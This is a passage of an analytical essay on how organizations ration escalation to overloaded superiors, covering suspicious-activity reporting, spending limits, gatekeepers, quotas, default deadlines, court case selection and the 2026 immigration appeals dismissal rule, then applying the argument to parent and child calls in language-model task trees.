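Takáts offers some American evidence for the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, began fining institutions for failing to report in 2002, and its fines reached $35 million in 2004. The number of reports filed each year by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly flat.

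This fits the model, but the evidence covers only one country over a few years. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and estimates of a hidden crime are too rough to rule out a real decline.

The number of reports has kept growing. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), institutions of all kinds filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day in 2025.

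These totals don't show how many reports were needless. Investigators also search the reports as needed, rather than reviewing each one as a manager would review referrals. They search them together with other filings, such as reports of large cash transactions, and made more than 63.9 million searches in 2025. Only 11.7% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch opened that year began with one of these filings, but in 88.6% of the cases it opened, at least one filing concerned the main suspect.

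Searching the reports makes false alarms much less harmful, since a needless report about someone nobody is investigating takes almost none of an investigator's time. But something else has to draw attention to the suspect first, so a true report about an unknown launderer can still get lost among millions of others.

### The Dutch exception

The Netherlands at first seemed to avoid the problem. Dutch institutions report "unusual" transactions to a government unit. The unit declares a transaction suspicious if its analysis finds enough investigative interest or a clear link to crime, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual report 2025* (2026). In 2005 the country began to rely more on the institutions' own judgment and less on fixed rules. Unger and van Waarden found that reports other than money transfers then fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007, whereas Takáts's model would lead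 one to expect more reports from nervous banks. In 2007, the unit judged 48% of the banks' reports suspicious.

Unger and van Waarden credit the cooperative Dutch legal culture, in contrast to the adversarial American one. But the Netherlands also raised one of the fixed thresholds for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced the number of reports even if the banks' attitudes hadn't changed. The figures also leave out money transfers, which made up 88% of all reports in 2007. The 48% covers a single year, so it can't show that the banks' reports had improved.

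Recent Dutch figures look much less favourable. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024*, reports rose from more than 2 million in 2023 to almost 3.5 million in 2024, while transactions declared suspicious fell from 180,578 to 118,408. Van Raak (2026), in *What financial crime as an ecosystem means for compliance*, gives about three million reports and 92,000 suspicious transactions for 2025. The suspicious share of reports was about 3% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with 21% in 2007.

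Part of this decline could come from the unit's limited capacity. If analysts have time to examine only a fixed number of reports, the share they declare suspicious will fall as the total rises, even if the reports are as good as before. Limited capacity would not explain why the number of suspicious transactions also fell, though a change in the unit's priorities might.

Needless reports can also come from the reporting rule itself, not only from fear of fines. Couvée, in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations*, describes a Dutch rule that made institutions report transactions solely because they involved countries on a European Union blacklist. The rule produced about 358,000 reports in one year and overwhelmed analysts at the Dutch financial intelligence unit. Fewer than 1% of the reports contained possible evidence of crime.

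### Two studies of Italian banks

Italy made a similar move from fixed rules to judgment in 2009. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied reports from Italian provinces over the next four years and concluded that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence. Their best support is the share of analysed reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit dismissed, which rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009 and was still 13.1% in 2010.

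The share then fell to 4.0% in 2011 and 5.4% in 2012, below its level before the change. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute this to a new computer system at the unit. But a faster system wouldn't turn a needless report into a useful one, so the banks may have learned the new procedure. The study also estimates how much evidence banks required from the number of reports relative to recorded crime, so a bank that got better at spotting launderers would seem to have lowered its standards.

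Gara, Manaresi and colleagues tested the effect of official pressure more directly in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019). They followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, including 325 that regulators inspected. They compared each inspected bank's reports before and after the visit with those of similar uninspected banks. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports afterwards, mostly because of inspections that led to a reprimand, a penalty or some other action.

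Reports that the intelligence unit rated high-risk and those it rated low-risk increased by similar amounts, and the high-risk share did not clearly change. If the banks had been crying wolf, the extra reports should have been mostly poor ones. The later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), also looked at what investigators did with the reports and found that the increase included reports relevant to investigations.

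Regulators did not choose the banks at random, so some unmeasured difference could explain part of the result. Even taken at face value, the result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which more pressure helps until the fine becomes excessive. Half of the bank-quarters in the Italian data had two reports or fewer, so many banks may have been reporting too little. Inspectors can also show a bank what it has missed, which a higher fine can't do.

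The Italian study also offers a rare test of whether stated confidence stays reliable under pressure. Italian banks have to rate the risk of each transaction they report, and the intelligence unit rates it again. Over the two years, banks rated about 65% of their reports high-risk, while the unit rated about 50% high-risk. After an inspection, the share that banks rated high-risk rose by about seven percentage points. The corresponding change in the unit's ratings was about three points and could easily have been due to chance. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions or wanted to look more diligent. Either way, a superior who relied on the banks' ratings would probably have overestimated how much the reports had improved.

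## How organizations ration escalation

Rationing means any rule that limits which referrals a superior considers, or how many. Galbraith's slack, by contrast, prevents exceptions from arising. If a factory has spare motors in stock, a late delivery needs no decision. If the factory manager instead agrees to hear only ten problems a day, someone else has to deal with any late delivery beyond that limit.

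Even without a rationing rule, an overloaded manager rations referrals by answering some and letting the rest lapse into default delegation. With a rule, the manager decides in advance which referrals to answer and tells the fitters. A fitter who knows on Monday that no answer is coming can then ask a colleague instead of losing the week waiting for one.

Any rule that limits escalation will turn away some genuine exceptions, cases where the superior would have made a better decision than the subordinate. Avoiding this entirely would require someone to examine every referral carefully, which is the work the rule is meant to save. So a rule has to be judged by the exceptions it loses as well as the time it saves. It also matters whether anyone would notice the losses, since a referral that never arrives leaves no bad decision to criticize.

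### Spending limits

The most familiar device is an authority threshold. For example, a foreman may approve repairs up to $500 but must refer anything above that to a manager. If half of all requests are for $500 or less, the manager handles half as many.

A sensible limit depends on how much a review saves. In the earlier example, a referral took up $40 of the manager's time. If the manager's review saves 4% of the amount at stake on average, it is worthwhile only for requests above $1,000. When the manager is close to saturation, each referral also delays all the others. If that delay does another $40 of harm, the limit should rise to $2,000. If nobody updates the limit for inflation, the manager will gradually receive smaller matters, since prices double in about 23 years at 3% a year.

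A spending limit misses decisions that cost little to carry out but can have expensive consequences. Drilling a new hole in a base plate costs almost nothing, but it may crack a pump. Limits can also tempt people to split one large purchase into several small ones. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied Czech public contracts after officials gained more discretion over those below certain values. Contracts bunched just under the limits, and these were more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners.

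Bunching of this kind is easy to see in a list of purchases, but the cracked pump is harder to trace because the accounts record only the price of the drilling. A manager could look for such cases by reviewing a small random sample of the foremen's small decisions each month.

### Gatekeepers

A triage tier puts someone between the people with problems and the people who can solve the hard ones. At a computer support desk, for example, the first person to answer resets passwords and passes more unusual faults to a specialist.

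Shumsky and Pinker (2003) modelled this arrangement in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*. A gatekeeper diagnoses each customer's problem, then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve more complex problems, so the firm has to decide how complex a problem must be before the gatekeeper should refer it.

Suppose an attempt by the gatekeeper costs $10 and a referral to a specialist costs $60. If the attempt fails, the customer still needs the specialist, and the delay and annoyance add another $20. An attempt therefore costs $10 plus $80 if it fails, which is cheaper on average than immediate referral when the chance of failure is below 50/80, or 62.5%. The gatekeeper should try any problem with more than a 37.5% chance of success. If the specialist is so busy that each referral effectively costs $120, the gatekeeper should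 try anything with more than about a 21% chance, even though more attempts will fail.

The firm may not know how hard each problem was or how able the gatekeeper is, so it cannot easily check how a gatekeeper decides which customers to refer. A gatekeeper can meet a target of referring one customer in five but refer the wrong customers. Shumsky and Pinker found that a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result, and that the firm may also need to reward the number of customers served.

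In the pump factory, suppose twenty referrals arrive each day and five of them need the manager. An assistant passes on 90% of those five and 20% of the others. The manager then receives 7.5 a day, which is within the capacity of ten, but the assistant fails to pass on one that needs the manager every two days on average. Some of these will come back when the assistant's answer fails, so the factory should count repeat complaints about the same fault. It should also sample cases the assistant closed, because a fitter who got a confident wrong answer may not complain. A large enough increase in referrals will still overload the assistant.

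### Bringing an answer

During the Second World War, a memorandum on "completed staff work" circulated in the US Army. It instructed a staff officer to study a problem, consult the other staff, work out the details and present the chief with a finished recommendation, so that the chief only had to approve or reject it. The officer was not to keep asking the chief about the details, however perplexing they were. A rough draft was acceptable if it was complete in substance.

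Requiring a recommendation with each referral reduces handling time more than it reduces the number of referrals. If a referral with a recommendation takes the factory manager 12 minutes instead of 48, the manager can handle forty a day instead of ten. Some referrals will also disappear, because a fitter who has to work out an answer may no longer need to ask.

Total work may well increase. If each of twenty daily referrals takes three hours to prepare, the fitters spend 60 hours to save the manager 12. That is worthwhile only if an hour of the manager's time is worth more than five of theirs, which it might be when other people are waiting for the manager.

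When people must bring a recommendation with each problem, the serious loss is that they may not report problems they can see but not solve. A fitter who hears an odd vibration may have no idea what causes it. If she believes she needs a recommendation before she can speak, she will probably keep quiet, and she is least likely to have one for the hardest problems. When she does recommend something, her manager sees only that option, which she worked out from her own part of the factory. After a failure, managers can ask whether anybody noticed something beforehand and why they did not report it. A simpler precaution is to exempt warnings of danger from the requirement.

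### Going up together

Disputes between departments tend to reach a superior one side at a time. For example, purchasing complains to its boss about engineering, engineering hears of it and complains to its own boss, and the two bosses start with different accounts. *Want Collaboration?* (Weiss and Hughes, 2005, *Harvard Business Review*) recommends joint escalation, which requires people who disagree to take the matter to their boss or bosses together.

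When the two sides of a dispute refer it jointly, the manager gets one referral instead of two and is spared much of the work of finding out what happened. Neither side gains by telling its version first, and because they have to agree on a description of the dispute, they may settle it themselves.

But the rule gives each side a veto over referral. If purchasing is content with the motors it has, it can put off the joint meeting for weeks while assembly falls behind. A junior engineer may also give up rather than face a senior buyer in front of the manager. A two-day deadline reduces both problems, because after it passes either side could go to the manager alone with a note that the other had declined to come. Counting these notes would also show which departments were using delay as a tactic.

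A deadline doesn't help when the two sides reach an agreement that harms someone else. Purchasing and assembly might agree to use an adapter plate that shortens the pump's life. Neither would then have a reason to tell the manager, who might first learn of the problem from customer complaints.

### Quotas

A quota limits referrals directly. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google engineers on keeping large computer services running, bases its quota on handling time. An on-call engineer, who responds to urgent alerts, needs about six hours on average to deal with an incident properly, including finding the cause, writing a report and fixing the underlying fault. A twelve-hour shift therefore has room for at most two incidents.

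Google's engineers still respond to the third incident of the night, but repeatedly exceeding the limit is a reason to change the system that produces the alerts, for instance by removing alerts that require no action. In extreme cases, the on-call team can hand responsibility for a service back to the developers who wrote it until it becomes more reliable. Under such a quota, engineers miss few genuine exceptions on the night itself, and the people who cause the load have to help reduce it.

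A hard quota, by contrast, refuses every referral above the limit. Suppose each of fifty fitters meets one genuine exception a week on average, at random, and may refer one a week. The quota matches average demand, and the manager can handle all fifty referrals, but about 37% of the exceptions will go unreferred because some fitters meet two or three in a week while others meet none. If the fitters share a pool of fifty referrals, only about 6% exceed the limit. Allowing each fitter two a week cuts the unreferred share to about 10%, but the manager could then receive up to a hundred.

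Fitters who refer early in the week can use up the shared pool on trivial matters, whereas individual quotas encourage each fitter to save her referral for something important. With either kind, the factory should record the referrals it refuses and review some of them later. Otherwise it won't know whether a fitter turned away by a full quota had found a loose bolt or a cracked casing.

### Deadlines with a stated default

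A subordinate can also write, "I will drill new holes on Thursday unless you tell me not to." Silence then counts as approval. Companies planning a large merger in the United States similarly notify the government and wait, usually for thirty days, and may go ahead if the agencies do nothing.

The manager doesn't have to answer referrals that need no change, and can use that time for the few that do. The fitter doesn't have to wait for a reply. Unplanned default delegation has the same outcome on Thursday, but with a stated default, the manager knows what will happen and the other departments have time to object.

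The default for an unanswered referral can be to go ahead or to stop, and the better choice is the one whose mistakes do less harm on average. Suppose the manager would approve drilling in 90% of cases, a wrongly drilled plate costs $600, and a needless wait for new motors costs $200. Drilling by default then loses an average of 10% × $600 = $60 per unanswered referral, while waiting loses 90% × $200 = $180, so drilling is better. If a wrong hole would ruin a $5,000 pump, drilling would lose $500 on average and waiting would be better, even though the manager would still usually approve.

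Genuine exceptions are at risk when the manager never opens the note. If the manager doesn't reply, the factory can't tell whether they read the note and agreed or were ill and never saw it. Having the manager tick each note after reading it would show which ones were read, though this would take up some of the time saved. The factory could then check how the unread cases turned out.

### How the Supreme Court chooses its cases

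Appeals courts use several of these devices together. The US Supreme Court once had to decide a large share of the cases that losing parties brought to it. Congress let the Court decline most of them in 1925 and removed nearly all of the remaining mandatory appeals in 1988. According to the Chief Justice's year-end report for 2024, the Court received 4,223 cases in the term that began in October 2023 and heard argument in 69, or about 1.6%.

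Choosing cases also takes time. A justice who spent 48 minutes on every petition would need about 3,400 hours, well over a working year. So the justices use their law clerks as gatekeepers. Most justices share a pool of clerks, in which one clerk summarizes each petition for all of them. If no justice asks to discuss a petition, it is denied by default, without a vote. If a petition reaches a vote, the Court takes the case if at least four of the nine justices agree.

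The U.S. Supreme Court declines to review many decisions that are wrong. Under its rules, it rarely takes a case because a lower court misapplied settled law. It looks for questions that matter beyond the parties, especially those on which lower courts disagree. This is easier to defend because the losing party has usually had one appeal already. A neglected legal question also tends to come up again in another case, and disagreement between courts makes it easy to notice. However, the party who lost the earlier case may not benefit when the Court settles the question later.

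An organization can keep the power to ration escalation after it no longer needs it. The U.S. Supreme Court decided around 150 cases a year in the early 1980s, more than twice as many as now. A lack of petitions cannot explain the drop, because thousands are still waiting. The Court may be choosing cases better, or the justices may be less willing to take on work.

### The immigration board's new default

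The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews decisions by immigration judges about who may stay in the United States. Either the immigrant or the government can appeal. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026) shows that the Board is badly overloaded. New appeals nearly doubled to 99,603 in fiscal year 2025, while the Board completed 35,362. In the next three months it received another 28,359 and completed 11,171, leaving 219,945 pending.

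The Board then completed nearly 46,400 cases in fiscal year 2026, its highest total in 20 years, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *EOIR Announces Fiscal Year 2026 Significant Accomplishments* (2026). At that pace, clearing 219,945 cases would take almost five years, even if no new ones arrived.

In February 2026 the government issued an interim rule that made dismissal the default. Under the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an appeal goes through these steps:

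1. The losing party files a notice of appeal within ten days of the judge's decision, instead of the previous thirty. Thirty days remain for asylum cases, unless the judge denied the application on certain grounds, such as applying more than a year after arrival.
2. The notice must raise every issue. The party loses the right to argue any issue left out.
3. A single Board member dismisses the appeal "without further consideration" or refers it to the full Board.
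4. To hear a referred appeal, a majority of the permanent members must vote for it within ten days of filing. If they hold no vote in time, the appeal counts as dismissed.
5. The Board issues a written dismissal within fifteen days of filing, and the immigration judge's decision becomes the final one for a federal court to review.

The default excludes appeals about releasing detained people on bond and some appeals about visas. It applies to appeals from both the government and immigrants. It does not apply to appeals already pending, so it stops the backlog from growing but removes no cases from it.

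The Board could already summarily dismiss an appeal for specific defects, such as lateness or a failure to give reasons. A single member could also affirm a judge's decision without writing an opinion, but only after finding that the result was correct, a finding the new default does not require.

### Whether the rule is in force

The default was due to take effect in March, but the day before, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck it down in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026) because the government had not first invited public comment. The court also removed the ten-day deadline and the waiver of unraised issues, but let other changes stand, including a requirement that both sides file their briefs at the same time.

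Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that the government has since considered 1,615 comments and published a final rule on November 17. *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* (Lerner, 2026) explains that the rule restores all three provisions, effective December 17, 2026. Until then, the deadline remains thirty days, and the Board still decides appeals on their merits unless they have one of the older defects. Lerner also describes a November 23 decision in which the Board held that it has no power to excuse a late appeal, even for a good reason.

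The March ruling was about how the government adopted the default. The five organizations that sued had also argued that the default breaks immigration law and is arbitrary, but the court did not decide either claim. Opponents could raise those objections against the final rule.

### The arguments for and against dismissal

The government's best argument is that the Board's review seldom changes anything. Between October 2023 and mid-September 2025, the Board sustained only 123 of 55,065 case appeals on the merits, about one in 450, by the Executive Office for Immigration Review's count. On this view, most immigrants wait years for the Board to agree with the judge, when a quick dismissal would let them go straight to a federal court and free the Board to work on the backlog and new legal questions. CIS, a research group that favours lower immigration, also presents the rule as a way for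 the Board to select its cases and work more efficiently.

The figure of 123 understates how often an appeal helps someone because it leaves out remands, in which the Board sends a case back to the judge, sometimes so that an immigrant can seek another form of relief. The Board was also overloaded. Huang found that overloaded federal courts tended to leave decisions alone, and if the Board does the same, its low reversal rate is weak evidence that the judges were right.

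The government also argues that the Board could not keep up even with more resources and better management. In the first quarter of fiscal 2025, the Board's 28 members completed about 300 cases each. By the last quarter, a smaller Board completed between 600 and 720 per member, counting temporary members. At that pace, the Board would need 40 to 47 members to handle new appeals arriving at the late-2025 rate. That is about three times its current fifteen permanent seats and far more members than it has ever had. The Board could keep up only if it were much larger or made much hastier decisions.

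Fees had not solved the problem either. Congress raised the charge for an appeal to $900 in 2025, but in the government's early experience this made no appreciable difference to the number filed. Some people can get the fee waived, and someone facing deportation has far more at stake than a bank that files an unnecessary report.

Critics object most to how little the Board will know when it dismisses an appeal. The immigration lawyers' association AILA points out that the Board will decide before anyone has transcribed the judge's oral decision. In *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17*, Valdez (2026) reports the government's reply that a summary dismissal does not prevent the Board from examining the file. But under the February rule, the Board receives the record only for appeals it has not dismissed, so in many cases the file may contain little more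 than the notice of appeal.

The members will have little time to examine each appeal. At the late-2025 rate, about 113,000 appeals arrive each year, or roughly 450 per working day. Fifteen members would each have to screen 30 a day, which allows 16 minutes per appeal if they do nothing else. Some appeals fall outside the default, and temporary members may be able to help, but the members also have a backlog to decide.

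A case gets a vote only if the first member refers it, and the vote may then block it. Suppose each member independently has a 40% chance of thinking that a case deserves a hearing. Under the Supreme Court's rule of four votes out of nine, the case has about a 52% chance of a hearing. Under a majority rule of eight votes out of fifteen, the chance is about 21%. Real members influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but a majority rule makes it easier to lose cases on which reasonable members differ.

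The short deadline makes errors by that first member more likely, because the rule in effect demands completed staff work within ten days from people who often have no lawyer. Only 33% of people in removal proceedings had one in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The government replies that someone whose appeal is dismissed can have up to 55 days to find a lawyer before the deadline for going to a federal court. By then, the immigrant may already have lost some arguments by leaving them out of the notice.

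Opposition to the rule extends beyond immigrants' lawyers. Fourteen former members of the Board signed the *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026) against it. EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026) describes a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally conservative research group, arguing that the rule denies people a fair hearing.

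Wrongly dismissed appeals would come to light mainly in federal court. But the courts will see only the cases that immigrants are able to pursue, and petitioning a court does not automatically halt a deportation. The government cannot take a Board decision to court, so if an immigration judge wrongly lets someone stay and the Board dismisses the government's appeal by default, the mistake will probably stand unless the attorney general steps in.

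The load may also move to the courts. AILA and the American Immigration Council argue in a joint comment that it will (AILA, 2026). The government expects no significant change in the share of decisions that people challenge in court, though it accepts that faster decisions could mean more petitions each year. If the Board dismissed 113,000 new appeals a year and decided 46,400 old ones, it would issue more than three times as many final decisions as in fiscal 2026, and if the same share went to court, petitions would also more than triple. The Board caused the surge that Huang studied by speeding up its decisions in 2002.

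The Board could fully review a random sample of the appeals it would otherwise dismiss by default, to estimate how many it would have sustained. At its recent pace, reviewing 1,000 of them a year would take one member less than six months. If the appeals are as hopeless as the government believes, the Board could expect to sustain only two or three of the 1,000.

### Choosing between the devices

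| Device | What it reduces | Conditions that favour it | Genuine exceptions most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Number of referrals | The price of a decision is a good guide to the harm a mistake would do | Cheap decisions with expensive consequences |
| Gatekeeper | Number of referrals | Most problems are easy, and an assistant can recognize the hard ones | Hard problems that look easy |
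| Completed staff work | Time per referral | Subordinates have the facts and the time, and the superior's time is much scarcer | Problems that people notice but cannot solve |
| Joint escalation | Duplicate referrals and time spent finding facts | Two sides of similar power both want a quick answer | Disputes where one side gains from delay, or both gain at a third party's expense |
| Quota | Number of referrals | Handling times are predictable, and those who cause the load can reduce it | Clusters of exceptions that arrive together |
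| Deadline, then go ahead | Time spent on answers | Subordinates are usually right and mistakes are reversible | Dangerous proposals that nobody reads |
| Deadline, then stop or dismiss | Time spent on answers | Acting wrongly does much more harm than failing to act | Sound requests that nobody reads |
| Free choice of cases | Number of full decisions | Someone has already reviewed the case, and important questions recur | Ordinary errors that matter only to one party |

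## Whether the argument applies to a parent call

Galbraith's argument requires a divided task, workers who meet situations the plan didn't cover, and a limit on how much the superior can take in. The superior need not be human. Theorists have applied similar arguments to machines before. Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure*, describes firms and markets in terms of tasks, messages and "processors", which can be people or machines. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, cites Galbraith and calls the limits of a bounded context "directly analogous" to the limits on human rationality.

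The analogy is reasonable, but Waites doesn't test it on referrals. The system Waites built uses some model calls to check other calls' drafts for invented facts, so it addresses unreliable subordinates rather than an overloaded superior. The limits also differ, because a manager runs short of time and a parent call runs short of room for text.

### Factored cognition

People were designing decomposition trees before language models could do the work in them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that a person could answer very hard questions by splitting them among copies of the same person, who could split the parts again. Ought, a nonprofit, studied the idea with human workers under the name "factored cognition". In a talk for Ought, Andreas (2018) describes a basic scheme in which each worker gets one question, about 15 minutes, and a workspace isolated from all the others.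 The worker can reply, write notes, or ask sub-questions, each of which goes to a different person. The worker divides the workspace's budget among the sub-questions, so the tree can't grow forever.

These workers have very small contexts. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 3,750 words in 15 minutes. Language models process text in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word, so that is about 5,000 tokens. If an objection takes 1,500 tokens, a worker who did nothing but read could read only three objections in that time.

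In the basic scheme, a child also can't ask its parent a question. It can only reply, and the reply ends its work. If it finds the question confused, it has to explain this in its answer, and the parent can then put a better question to a new child. Andreas mentions clarifying questions as a possible extra action, and Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works out some alternatives. For example, a child that doesn't know which unit to answer in can start a sub-question with access to a record of the workspaces above it, and look for the unit there. This works only if the record contains the answer, so if nobody above has thought about units, someone still has to choose one.

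Ought worries less about workers raising too many objections than about them raising none when something is wrong. In a large tree, each worker may act sensibly on what they can see, but some failures may still go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole tree.

Current software is less strict. In Anthropic's agent software, a child normally receives only the text of its instruction from its parent's conversation, much as in Ought's scheme, but some children can message other agents by name. Vstorm's *Parent-Child Questions*, the documentation for another software library, describes a tool that lets a child ask its parent a question and wait for the answer. The designer can limit the number of questions per task, and the example allows three.

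### Do the four premises hold?

Uncertainty does limit how well a parent call can plan, since it often writes the subtasks before any call has looked closely at the material. Splitting the task can also create uncertainty. Suppose the parent's context includes a note that a database table was renamed last week, but the parent leaves this out of the instructions. A fitter might have heard about such a change from coworkers, but a child call that can't find the table will object, even though the parent had the answer.

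On the other hand, a parent can often plan more thoroughly than a manager can. It can send one child to explore before it writes the other instructions, or, as Andreas suggests, use part of its budget to first ask a sub-question about how to approach the task.

Some exceptions can be settled without a wide view, in a tree or in a factory. A child can search for the renamed table and carry on. But it is less able than the fitter to tell whether its problem is local, because it may not know what the other subtasks are. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that subordinate agents in these systems generally can't see the full task. Depending on how cautious it is, a child may therefore refer exceptions that a fitter would settle alone, or settle some that it should refer.

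The claim about the common superior was weak for a factory, where the foreman can telephone the engineer. It is much stronger in Ought's basic scheme, where two children can communicate only through a call above them both. *InconLens* (2026) likewise describes the central agent as the one that keeps a global view of progress. But the people who build the trees choose how calls communicate, and they could let children message each other.

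The parent can also lack information about its children's work. Children often return finished work without reporting the choices they made, and *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) points out that a parent cannot detect conflicts it cannot see. If one child stores prices in cents and another reads them as dollars, neither will report a problem, and both reports may look fine. Only the parent could settle the conflict, but nothing in its context reveals it.

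### How many objections fit

Galbraith's remaining premise is that the superior can properly decide only a limited number of cases. Suppose a parent call can read 200,000 tokens and needs 80,000 of them for the task and its own reasoning, which leaves 120,000 for objections. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, children often return summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so 1,500 is a fair guess for an objection that explains what went wrong. The parent then has room for 120,000 / 1,500 = 80 objections, or 800 if each child cuts its objection to 150 tokens.

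The short versions may omit details the parent needs. A child might report in a 150-token objection that the price table is missing, and mention only in the full version that another table has a similar name but lists prices before tax. A parent that read only the short version might send the child to the wrong table.

The parent could also use 30,000 tokens to read short versions of 200 objections, and the other 90,000 to read 60 of them in full. Ought describes "pointers" that would allow this. A pointer stands for a long text, which a worker opens only when necessary. But the short version has to show that the long one is worth opening, and it won't if the child didn't identify the important detail.

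Eighty is also an upper limit, because the parent has to read results as well as objections. Suppose it has 60 children and each eventually returns a result of 1,500 tokens, for a total of 90,000. If an objection and the parent's reply together take 2,000 tokens, there is room for only 15 objections. The parent has enough room if a tenth of the children's attempts end in an objection, since it can then expect about seven objections. If a quarter do, it can expect about 20, which is too many. A limit of three questions per child wouldn't prevent this, because 60 children could still ask 180 questions.

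Different software handles a full context differently. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes a guard that estimates the context's size before each call. If the text is too long, the guard compresses it, then summarizes it more deeply, then moves some of it into files. If the text still doesn't fit, the guard returns an error. A parent may therefore lose important details from its objections before anything visibly fails.

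Performance can also decline long before the context is full. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the text gets longer, and describes the decline as gradual rather than sudden. Patel (2026), in *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, found that a parent's answers became much less accurate as the number of children rose from three to ten, even though the text filled less than 2% of the context. So a parent may be able to decide far fewer than 80 objections properly.

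### The load on the root

A parent with ten children cannot receive 80 objections in one round. But the root, the call at the top of the tree, can receive objections from much further down if the calls in between pass them up. Suppose every call above the bottom level has *b* children and the tree has *d* levels of splitting. The bottom level then has *b*^*d* calls, known as leaves. A share *p* of the leaves object, and each call between the leaves and the root passes up a share *q* of the objections it receives. An objection has to get through *d* − 1 of these middle calls, so

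objections at the root = *b*^*d* × *p* × *q*^(*d* − 1)

Each added level multiplies the number of leaves by *b*, but it also adds a layer of calls that passes up only a share *q*. The load on the root therefore changes by a factor of *bq*. With ten children per call, an objection rate of 10% and a pass-up share of 30%, the load triples with each level:

| Depth | Leaves | Objections at the leaves | Objections at the root | If middle calls also object 10% of the time |
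|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 27 | 40 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 81 | 121 |

At depth five, the root receives one more objection than it has room for, but that tree contains 111,111 calls. A tree of depth three would give its root 81 objections only if 90% of its leaves objected. If the middle calls passed up fewer than one objection in ten, *bq* would be below 1, and each added level would reduce the load on the root.

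A deeper tree can send fewer objections to the root. If 1,024 leaves sit under two levels of splitting, with 32 children per call, the root receives about 31 objections, compared with 9 in the deeper tree with 1,000 leaves and ten children per call. This assumes that calls in both trees pass up the same share of objections. A call with 32 children covers more of the task than one with ten, so it might settle a larger share itself.

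The pass-up share depends heavily on how the parent groups the subtasks. Suppose every objection concerns a conflict between two leaves, and the parent has assigned subtasks to branches at random. In the tree with 1,000 leaves, the two leaves will be in different main branches about 90% of the time, and then the root is the only call above both. About 90 of the 100 objections, rather than nine, will therefore need the root. Ideally, the subtasks would form what Simon called a nearly decomposable system, in which, as Waites explains, the parts of each subsystem affect each other far more than they affect the rest.

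The formula also counts every objection as a separate message. A middle call could instead combine everything it can't settle into one report, and then the root would never read more than ten reports in a round, however deep the tree. This keeps the context from overflowing, but the reports have to leave things out, so the root may lack facts it needs even when it has plenty of free context. If each middle call keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail has about a 73% chance of reaching the root of a tree of depth four.

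### Copying and rerunning the parent

A factory needs weeks to hire a second manager, but software can copy a parent call almost at once. The copy, which Anthropic calls a "fork", starts with everything the original had read. Ten copies with 120,000 free tokens each have room for 800 full objections in total. Copying early is important because a copy of a parent that has already used 190,000 tokens has room for only six objections.

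But the copies may disagree. Suppose two children object that their instructions don't specify a date format. One copy of the parent tells the first child to write "5 December 2026", and another tells the second child to expect "2026-12-05". Either format would be fine if both children used it, but the second child's program can't read the first one's file. If ten copies share out the objections at random, 90% of linked pairs of objections will go to different copies. If each copy then picks at random between two equally good answers, 45% of linked pairs will get inconsistent answers.

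That figure is probably too high, since copies of the same model will often pick the same answer. But each copy has read different objections, which may lead it to a different choice. Assigning linked objections to the same copy would help, although something first has to work out which ones are linked.

Alternatively, the copies could work one after another, each with a list of the earlier rulings. The list would be a version of the code of laws that Taylor expected a shop to build up. At 100 tokens per ruling, a list of 800 rulings takes up 80,000 tokens and leaves the next copy room for 26 objections. After 1,200 rulings there is no room left, unless someone condenses the list. Working in sequence is also slower.

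A parent call can also start afresh for each objection, with only the task and that one objection in its context. It doesn't get tired, so it can give the eightieth objection the same attention as the first. Starting afresh saves context but takes more computation, because deciding 80 objections this way means processing 81,500 tokens 80 times, or about 6.5 million tokens, instead of 200,000.

A parent call can suffer something like fatigue within a single long run. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a parent reasons worse at its fiftieth step than at its tenth, because its whole history goes back into the context at every step. A restart clears that history, including anything useful that wasn't saved. It may not correct a mistake, because the same model reading the same text may well repeat it. For the same reason, agreement among five runs is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent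 opinions.

### One mistake, many objections

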